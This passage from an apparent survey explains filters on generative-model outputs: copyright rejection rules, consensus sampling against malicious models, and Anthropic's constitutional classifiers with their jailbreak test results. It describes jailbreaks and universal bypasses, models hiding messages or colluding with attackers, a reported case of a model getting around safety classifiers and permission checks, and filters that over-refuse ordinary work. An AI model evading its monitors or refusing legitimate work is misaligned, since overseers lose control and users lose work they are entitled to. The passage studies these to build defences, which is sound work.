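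Even a model retrained without someone's data may reveal facts about them that it can infer from other sources, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out. A filter could catch those answers. Fine-tuning meant to remove facts often only suppresses them. The brief further training mentioned earlier can recover them, and Tiwary and colleagues cite translated questions and adversarial prompts as other ways to do so. Choosing between fine-tuning and a filter therefore often means choosing whether to suppress facts in the weights or outside them.

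A filter outside the weights is easier to inspect and undo than a change to the weights. An operator of ICCU can reverse a removal by deleting its rules, which helps if the request was a mistake but also proves that the model still had the knowledge. The rules describe what people asked to hide, so the operator has to protect them too. A filter works only while the operator controls the sampler, so it gives no protection once the weights are public. Retraining without the data is the surest way to remove its direct influence before a release, though it costs the most.

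A developer can also combine the approaches. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) trains the model to give forgotten and retained material different scores, then replaces an answer with a refusal if its score crosses a threshold. Thaker and colleagues suggest using a prompt to hide the data until the developer can fine-tune the model. A temporary filter would also suit a developer that regularly trains new models, since it could cover the months between a removal request and the first model trained without the data.

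## Rejecting by comparison with other models: copyright and consensus

The filters described so far all need the unwanted material to be specified in some way, even if only through a copy of the model trained to forget it, as in GAPVEIL. With copyright, an operator often can't specify it. The training data may contain millions of protected works, and courts ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to one of them, which has no agreed measure. But the operator can still compare models. If one model gives a text a high probability and another that was not trained on the source gives it a very low one, the first has probably memorized it.

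### A filter that needs no list of protected works

To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the copier had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) therefore compare a model with a "safe" model trained without the protected work. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, it makes no output more than 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model for that work does. They turn this comparison into a rejection rule called CP-k.

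Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation. Instead, the developer splits the training data into two halves and trains one model on each, q₁ and q₂. If each work appears in only one half, at least one of these models never saw it. If a work can appear in up to m training items, m+1 parts are enough. A main model p, which can train on all the data, writes the outputs:

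1. Draw an output y from p for the prompt x.
2. Compute the probability of y under p, q₁ and q₂.
3. Accept y if p(y|x) is at most 2ᵏ times q₁(y|x) and at most 2ᵏ times q₂(y|x). Otherwise draw again.

Suppose q₁ outputs one memorized poem half of the time, q₂ outputs a different poem half of the time, and otherwise both output the same original texts with the same probabilities. If the program uses q₁ as the main model, it rejects q₁'s poem at any threshold, because q₂ never outputs that poem. It accepts everything else, so it needs two draws on average.

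The program doesn't need information about which works are under copyright, but whoever prepares the data must keep all copies of a work in the same half. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, consider this impossible to do completely with data from the internet, which is full of excerpts, quotations and fan fiction. The rule can also wrongly reject statements of fact, which copyright doesn't protect. If the main model learned a fact from a single document, one of the other models may give a very low probability to a sentence stating it.

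### Why more rejections weaken the guarantee

The program returns an accepted output with probability p(y|x)/A(x), where A(x) is the acceptance rate for the prompt. Since p(y|x) is at most 2ᵏ·q(y|x) for every accepted output, adding up all the outputs that resemble a given work gives

chance of copying ≤ (2ᵏ/A(x)) · (chance under a model that never saw the work).

Suppose k is 5 and a model that was not trained on a certain poem would produce something like it once in a billion outputs. At an acceptance rate of 0.9, the factor is 32/0.9, or about 36, so the chance of copying is at most 1 in 28 million, and the program makes 1.1 draws on average. At an acceptance rate of 0.01, the factor is 3,200, so the chance of copying is at most about 1 in 310,000, and the program makes 100 draws on average. A low acceptance rate therefore weakens the protection as well as requiring more draws, because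 rescaling also makes any copies that pass more likely.

A stricter threshold therefore doesn't always help. If lowering k from 5 to 3 reduced the acceptance rate from 0.9 to 0.1, the factor would rise from 36 to 80. Chen and colleagues saw this problem in a small model that predicts the next word. Even with a threshold of 1, the bound they calculated stayed above 1 for most prompts.

The limit depends on the overlap between q₁ and q₂, which is the sum over all outputs of the smaller of their two probabilities. If the overlap is 1%, no sampler that always returns something can guarantee a factor below 100 relative to both models.

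### Tests on images and text

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on a diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They added many copies of two extra images to the training data, about 2% of the total, and put each image's copies in a different half of the data. The main model reproduced both images. With k set to 500, the filter rejected 3.5% of draws, so it needed an average of 1.04 draws per accepted image. The researchers found no copies among 2,000 accepted images. The log ratios formed two separate groups, one of which contained exactly the copies, so the filter identified them even though no one had specified which images to reject.

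The mathematical guarantee was much weaker than this result. It allows copying to be up to 2⁵⁰¹ times as likely as under the safe model. The bound is this loose partly because the program can't easily compute the probability of a finished image and instead compares the probabilities of the whole series of denoising steps. Vyas and colleagues argue that the bound may still be meaningful, because they estimate the chance of producing one exact image by accident at around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. That estimate covers only exact copies, though, and an image can infringe copyright without matching every pixel.

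For text, they tested a related method that combines q₁ and q₂ at each token instead of rejecting whole outputs. It slightly improved the prediction of ordinary text, but they didn't measure copying. Studies that measured copying disagree about how well the method works. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that included 600 passages repeated 40 times each, and the method substantially reduced memorization. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, found that it could let one model dominate the output and reproduce text it had memorized. Their own method gives less weight to whichever model has assigned the higher probability to the text so far. It reduced copying more than 25-fold in models they had deliberately made to memorize their training data.

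Long texts are a problem for both kinds of method because small differences between models add up. In a test with GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found that the logarithm of the bound grew roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. An accidental copy also becomes less likely as the text gets longer, and in Vyas and colleagues' larger language model this second effect was on average about fourteen times as strong as the first. But averages over ordinary text are a poor guide to memorized passages, where the models differ most.

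A more recent method, *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), avoids splitting the data by comparing the main model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the program moves the main model's probabilities toward the small model's until the KL divergence from the small model fits a budget, and it saves any unused budget for later tokens. This removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the two models while keeping the text nearly as fluent and factual. With a main model of 70 billion weights, generation took about 1.1 times as long. The guarantee limits the average divergence, which is weaker than CP-k's limit on every output.

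### How copying can happen within the guarantee

Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can be near access-free and still let users copy its training data word for word. In one proof, a model answers the prompt "1" with the first bit of its training data, "2" with the second, and so on. A safe model that answers with coin flips gives each correct bit with probability one half, so the real model is at most twice as likely to give any answer. The real model therefore satisfies the definition with k = 1, but a user can recover the entire dataset by asking for each bit in turn.

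Another proof uses a single prompt that describes a work's ideas without using any of its wording. Suppose q₁ always answers this prompt with the work, while q₂ writes an ordinary text but has a tiny probability of producing the work. Vyas and colleagues' basic algorithm takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescales the results to sum to one. Only the work has a positive probability under both models, so after rescaling its probability is 1. The theorem still holds, but the bound for this prompt is too loose to rule anything out.

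CP-k can fail differently in such a case, by rejecting every draw and never finishing. Capping the number of draws guarantees that it stops and gives a bound that doesn't depend on the acceptance rate. With at most R draws, the chance that a request returns a copy is at most R·2ᵏ times the chance under the safe model. In the example with k = 5 and an acceptance rate of 0.01, a cap of four lowers the factor from 3,200 to 126, but only because 96% of requests get no answer.

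Cohen's models are artificial, and he accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings. He also discusses an experimental attack by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi on a text-to-image model protected by a variant of CP-k. When they used a protected image's original caption as the prompt, 0.40% of outputs infringed. Optimizing the prompts for the attack raised this to 8.52%, and keeping the closest match from repeated requests raised it to 77.36%. Their variant fixed the acceptance rate instead of k, so the theorem doesn't directly apply, but Cohen considers the results strong evidence of weaknesses in CP-k.

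His alternative definition covers everything a user does with a model, including sending many prompts and editing the results. It is named after clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original itself. A user is β-blameless if, for each protected work, their chance of copying it would be at most β with a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a chance κ of copying with the real model.

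Under mild assumptions, this definition excludes the models in Cohen's proofs, because someone who knows only a work's ideas would be very unlikely to reproduce its wording in the clean room. It doesn't protect a user who pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Its main practical weakness is that nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless.

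### Consensus among models when some may be unsafe

CP-k assumes that the developer trained all the models honestly. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the comparison to models that might be malicious. Such a model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or a security flaw in a long program, and some hidden content is provably impossible to detect efficiently from the output alone. Their method uses several models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, though nobody knows which.

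For m models, each round has two steps:

1. Pick one of the m models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the output's probability under every model, and accept it with probability (average of the s lowest probabilities)/(average of all m).

If the program accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. An ordinary picture might have probabilities of 8, 10 and 12 in a million under them. The two lowest average 9 and all three average 10, so the program accepts the picture 90% of the time. A picture with a hidden message might have a probability of 30% under the malicious model and one in a billion under each of the others. The program accepts that picture once in 100 million times.

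The chance of drawing a given output in one round is the average of the probabilities that the m models assign to it. Multiplying by the acceptance ratio gives the chance of drawing and accepting it, which is the average of the s lowest probabilities. That can't exceed the average over the s safest models. Over R rounds, the chance of returning an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of those s models. This safety bound holds for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define or recognize them.

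How often the method abstains depends on overlap. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, each round succeeds at least 10% of the time, so with R rounds the program abstains at most 0.9ᴿ of the time, or 35% for ten rounds. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the models can improve on this trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk.

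The test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources. Two sources were ordinary samples from the same image model, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The test was easy because the ordinary sources overlapped completely and the malicious one gave all its probability to a single picture.

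Independently trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, since even small differences in punctuation habits can add up over many sentences. If the overlap were one in a million, the program would need around a million rounds to have a good chance of returning anything, and the risk bound would rise by the same factor. The method is better suited to short or tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes or no. It also discards good answers that only one model is likely to give, and it offers little protection against a jailbreak that works on most of the models.

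#### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes what happens after R failed rounds. Its method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, keeps the rejected candidates and shortlists up to s of them with the highest acceptance ratios. For each one, it adds up the m−s highest model probabilities, and it returns the candidate with the largest sum. It never abstains, but the risk bound gains an extra term:

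(chance that all R rounds fail) · (chance that the fallback output is unsafe).

According to the paper, the first factor becomes negligible as R grows, but when there is little overlap, this could take an impractical number of rounds. The fallback can also favor a malicious model's outputs, because a very high probability under that model makes the sum large. In the image test above, two rounds would both fail about a quarter of the time. If either candidate contained a hidden number, the fallback would choose it, so about 22% of requests would return an image with a hidden number. Ordinary consensus sampling would abstain in those cases.

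In experiments with mostly simulated unsafe models, the new method raised the share of requests answered by a safe model from 12.6% to 77.4% and cut abstentions from 75.8% to zero. It also raised the share answered by an unsafe model from about 12% to 23%, which makes it worse for someone trying to avoid a rare disaster. It is more useful to someone who must have an answer, since a larger share of its answers came from safe models.

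### What fine-tuning could offer

Fine-tuning against particular outputs needs examples or a score, so it is no easier than filtering when nobody can recognize those outputs. But training can limit how much a model depends on any single work. Differentially private training adds noise so that including or removing one training item changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of about e^ε. Unlike CP-k, it protects against any number of prompts and still works after the developer releases the weights. Abad and colleagues point out that differentially private training is hard to scale to models with billions of weights and makes them noticeably worse. Measures that need less computation, such as stopping training early, reduce memorization but don't guarantee a limit on it.

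Cohen proves that differentially private training meets his clean-room definition if no protected expression appears in more than one training item. He thinks building such a dataset is infeasible for training a large model from scratch but feasible, though expensive, for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. The guarantee is still modest. With 20,000 protected works and ε = 5, the chance of copying could be up to about three million times the user's chance in the clean room, so a user with a one-in-a-billion chance there would have a limit of about 0.3%. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data, not works the model memorized earlier.

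Fine-tuning could also make rejection more practical by increasing the overlap between models, much as GUARD trains a proposal to pass its filter more often. Vyas and colleagues trained their image models with the same random noise to make them more alike. Kalai and colleagues suggest training large models to stay close to a small one that is unlikely to hide anything, or having the large models give hints while the small model writes the answer. However, models that are more alike are also more likely to share a fault, and comparing them can't reveal an unsafe output that they all tend to produce.

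## Blocking dangerous answers in deployed chatbots

Companies that run public chatbots filter out a few kinds of answer that could do great harm, such as instructions for making chemical or biological weapons. Some users write jailbreaks to get those answers, so the filter has to withstand repeated attempts while rarely interrupting the millions of users who ask about something else. Anthropic has published detailed tests of two generations of such a filter, beginning with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

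### From written rules to a detector

The developers start with a list of plain-English rules, which they call a constitution, naming kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. In an example from Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model invents new attacks. The developers add harmless material from contractors and fine-tune two language models on the whole collection as detectors. People had to label 166,210 snippets for the story filter, but these examples come with labels because a model wrote them to fit a category. To cover a new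 danger, the developers edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the detectors, without changing the chatbot.

The rules for allowed content are meant to limit false alarms. Without examples of harmless chemistry, a detector could learn to block the whole subject.

### Stopping an answer partway

One detector reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, so that users can see the text as it appears instead of waiting for the complete answer. After each token, this second detector estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program stops the answer there.

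Each training example has one label for the whole text, but the detector has to give an estimate at every token. Training starts by comparing each token's estimate separately with that label, then gradually switches to comparing the highest estimate so far. This matches how the detector works in use, where a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer and lower estimates afterwards can't restore it.

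Errors in the surrounding software can also let dangerous text through. In one test, Sharma and colleagues traced an attacker's apparently complete success to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the detector had triggered.

### The first attack tests

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly every question in a field. Someone making a weapon needs many answers. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because it works at nearly every step.

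In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and used smaller detectors. This version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant. The share of machine-generated jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

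In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper successor

One of the three changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) was a detector that checks the question and answer together. The earlier output detector checked each answer without the question, and attackers had learned to exploit that. The new detector used 50% more computation than the old pair of detectors but more than halved the rate of serious failures.

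To save computation, the researchers then put a less compute-intensive detector in front. It checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the better detector. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the threshold for flagging a conversation can be very low. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2001 program for finding objects in pictures, which used a quick test to discard most candidates.

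The last change replaced the lightweight detector with a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers the chatbot computes internally while it writes. In the paper's example, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. During training, the researchers average the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't stop an answer. The final system escalates about 5.5% of traffic and judges those conversations by combining the probe's score with that of a separate detector. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

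Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious failure of the filter if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation relative to the old design | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for prompt and answer | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
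| One detector for both | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a large saving, with the final system adding only about 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

The improvement in security is less certain. The last row is based on one failure in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage system's failure rate, the expected number of failures in that many attempts is 1.7, and one or none would occur by chance about half the time. Even at the old design's rate, one or none would occur about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours, but nobody in the bounty program found one for the two-stage system either. Experts working outside the program did find one for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated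 tools.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop from the old design in the table is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused fewer ordinary requests than the final one.

### Why these systems refuse instead of drawing again

In most of the earlier cases, the program drew another sample after a rejection. These chatbots stop after the first rejection, because a hostile user chooses prompts for which almost every answer is unwanted.

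Suppose a jailbreak makes every answer to some prompt dangerous, and the detector misses 1% of them. A system that refuses after the first rejection gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time. If it makes up to fifty draws, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

Without a limit, the program would always end with a dangerous answer, and so would one that returned the safest of sixteen.

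Redrawing is also riskier than refusing when a few of the draws are harmless, as in the earlier estimate for the nudity filter.

The 39.5% figure is the worst case for a detector with an average miss rate of 1%. If the detector instead misses every dangerous answer to one hostile prompt in a hundred and catches all of them for the other prompts, fifty draws are no riskier than one. Real detectors probably fall between these two cases.

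If the chatbot refuses, an attacker can still send the same prompt fifty times, but the company can see a long run of blocked requests from one account. Anthropic says its public test left out defenses such as investigating users who repeatedly set off the detectors and updating the detectors in response. A program that automatically redraws blocked answers makes the extra attempts for the attacker.

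When a detector wrongly rejects an answer to an honest user because of an unlucky choice of words, drawing a second answer is better than refusing, but if the topic caused the false alarm, the detector would probably reject the second answer too. Redrawing also works poorly when the chatbot displays text as it generates it, because the user may already have read half of the rejected answer.

### Safety training on the same attacks

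Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from their first attack test through several versions of the chatbot. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the prompt detector to the safety-trained model reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both detectors reduced it to 0.5%.

The starting rates are low probably because many attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that the meaning changed, and even the unguarded model gave no harmful answer. The machine-generated jailbreaks included only prompts that worked on an unguarded model, and 86% of those also worked on the safety-trained one. Safety training therefore looks much weaker against the machine-generated jailbreaks than against the attackers' questions, but the detectors cut successful attacks by a factor of 20 to 30 on both tests.

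The two comparisons don't show how much fine-tuning could achieve at its best, because neither includes a chatbot fine-tuned on the detectors' training data. The chatbot had ordinary safety training for every kind of request, while the detectors were trained on large numbers of jailbreaks in the field being tested.

Developers have reasons to use both safety training and a separate detector. Safety training covers every topic, adds no computation per answer, and lets the model answer the harmless part of a question. Unlike a detector, it also stays with the weights if someone releases them. But its results can vary from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A detector can catch some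 of those responses in the fields it covers.

Filters also let a company offer different levels of access to one model. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has stricter filters for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes these filters in Mythos for organizations it has vetted. If Anthropic instead trained the model to refuse all such work, vetted researchers couldn't use it for that work either, unless Anthropic maintained a second model for them.

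### What users lose to false alarms

The newest pair, released in November 2026, keeps this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards in both fields as strong. Other developers use similar designs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system from 2025 in which a fast detector picks out conversations about biology and a second detector, which uses more compute, examines them.

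When the detector raises an alarm, Fable can pass the request to a weaker model instead of refusing. The weaker model has less knowledge that could be dangerous. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as calling this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". In rejection sampling terms, the program redraws once from a safer proposal. Redrawing repeatedly from the stronger model would give the detector more chances to miss a dangerous answer.

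When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That limit is far above the 0.05% in the table, though a session can contain many requests and the filters covered much more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to block almost all biology questions at launch rather than delay the release by weeks or months.

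The false alarms were spread unevenly around the 5% average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards. On a test of longer tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that the filter diverted to the weaker Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the filter diverted about 15% of the tasks. The loss was small because Opus 4.8 could do many of the same tasks.

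In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the detector. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about lab results or symptoms now reach Fable, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so the public version remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Fine-tuning the chatbot wouldn't have removed this problem, because a vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon can ask the same question.

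The cybersecurity filters have changed in a similar way. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned in July, after a jailbreak had led to US export controls, with a new detector that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The figure applies only to that technique. Anthropic kept the filters for Fable 5.1 cautious enough that they still block some harmless work, but they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. The company found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

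### Can a weaker filter guard a stronger model?

A filter that needs little computation is usually much less capable than the chatbot it guards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that such a filter can't always work if it reads prompts, has no access to the model's weights and must let ordinary prompts through. For some models, there are prompts that produce harmful answers and that no filter much faster than the model can tell from ordinary ones.

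The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles lock a message quickly, but opening one takes a long computation that nobody can shorten. In one proposed design, opening the puzzle requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle, but the filter finishes too soon to do so.

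Two further theorems also apply to slower filters, as long as their running time grows only polynomially. In both, the model cooperates with the hostile user. The first uses a secret key that they share and assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The second uses a public key belonging to the model and assumes public-key encryption.

A fourth theorem covers filters that read answers. For any model, there is a second model of similar speed and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model, again assuming time-lock puzzles exist. The theorem matters only where harm is hard to recognize because, as Ball and colleagues note, an output filter is otherwise trivial to build. Their example is a long business plan that subtly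 recommends excluding certain clients, which is harder to recognize as harmful than plainly written instructions for making a weapon.

The theorems prove only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues accept that their models may be contrived, but reply that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real thefts. There is also slight evidence that models sometimes work against their filters. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases are very different from sharing a secret key with an attacker, but they mean that developers can't assume a model will cooperate with its filter.

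The theorems also apply only to filters outside the model. The probe in the 2026 system reads the chatbot's internal computations, so the theorems don't rule out its success.

A newer method uses the chatbot itself as the detector. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude judge each conversation right after it answers. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the text, and the judge becomes more capable whenever the model does. But a jailbreak that gets the model to answer might also affect its judgment. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger detector rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Its false alarm rate was 1%, which would be twenty times the refusal rate of the 2026 filter if each alarm blocked an answer. Self-assessment comes too late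 to block the answer it judges, but it gives each conversation a priority score for human review. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.
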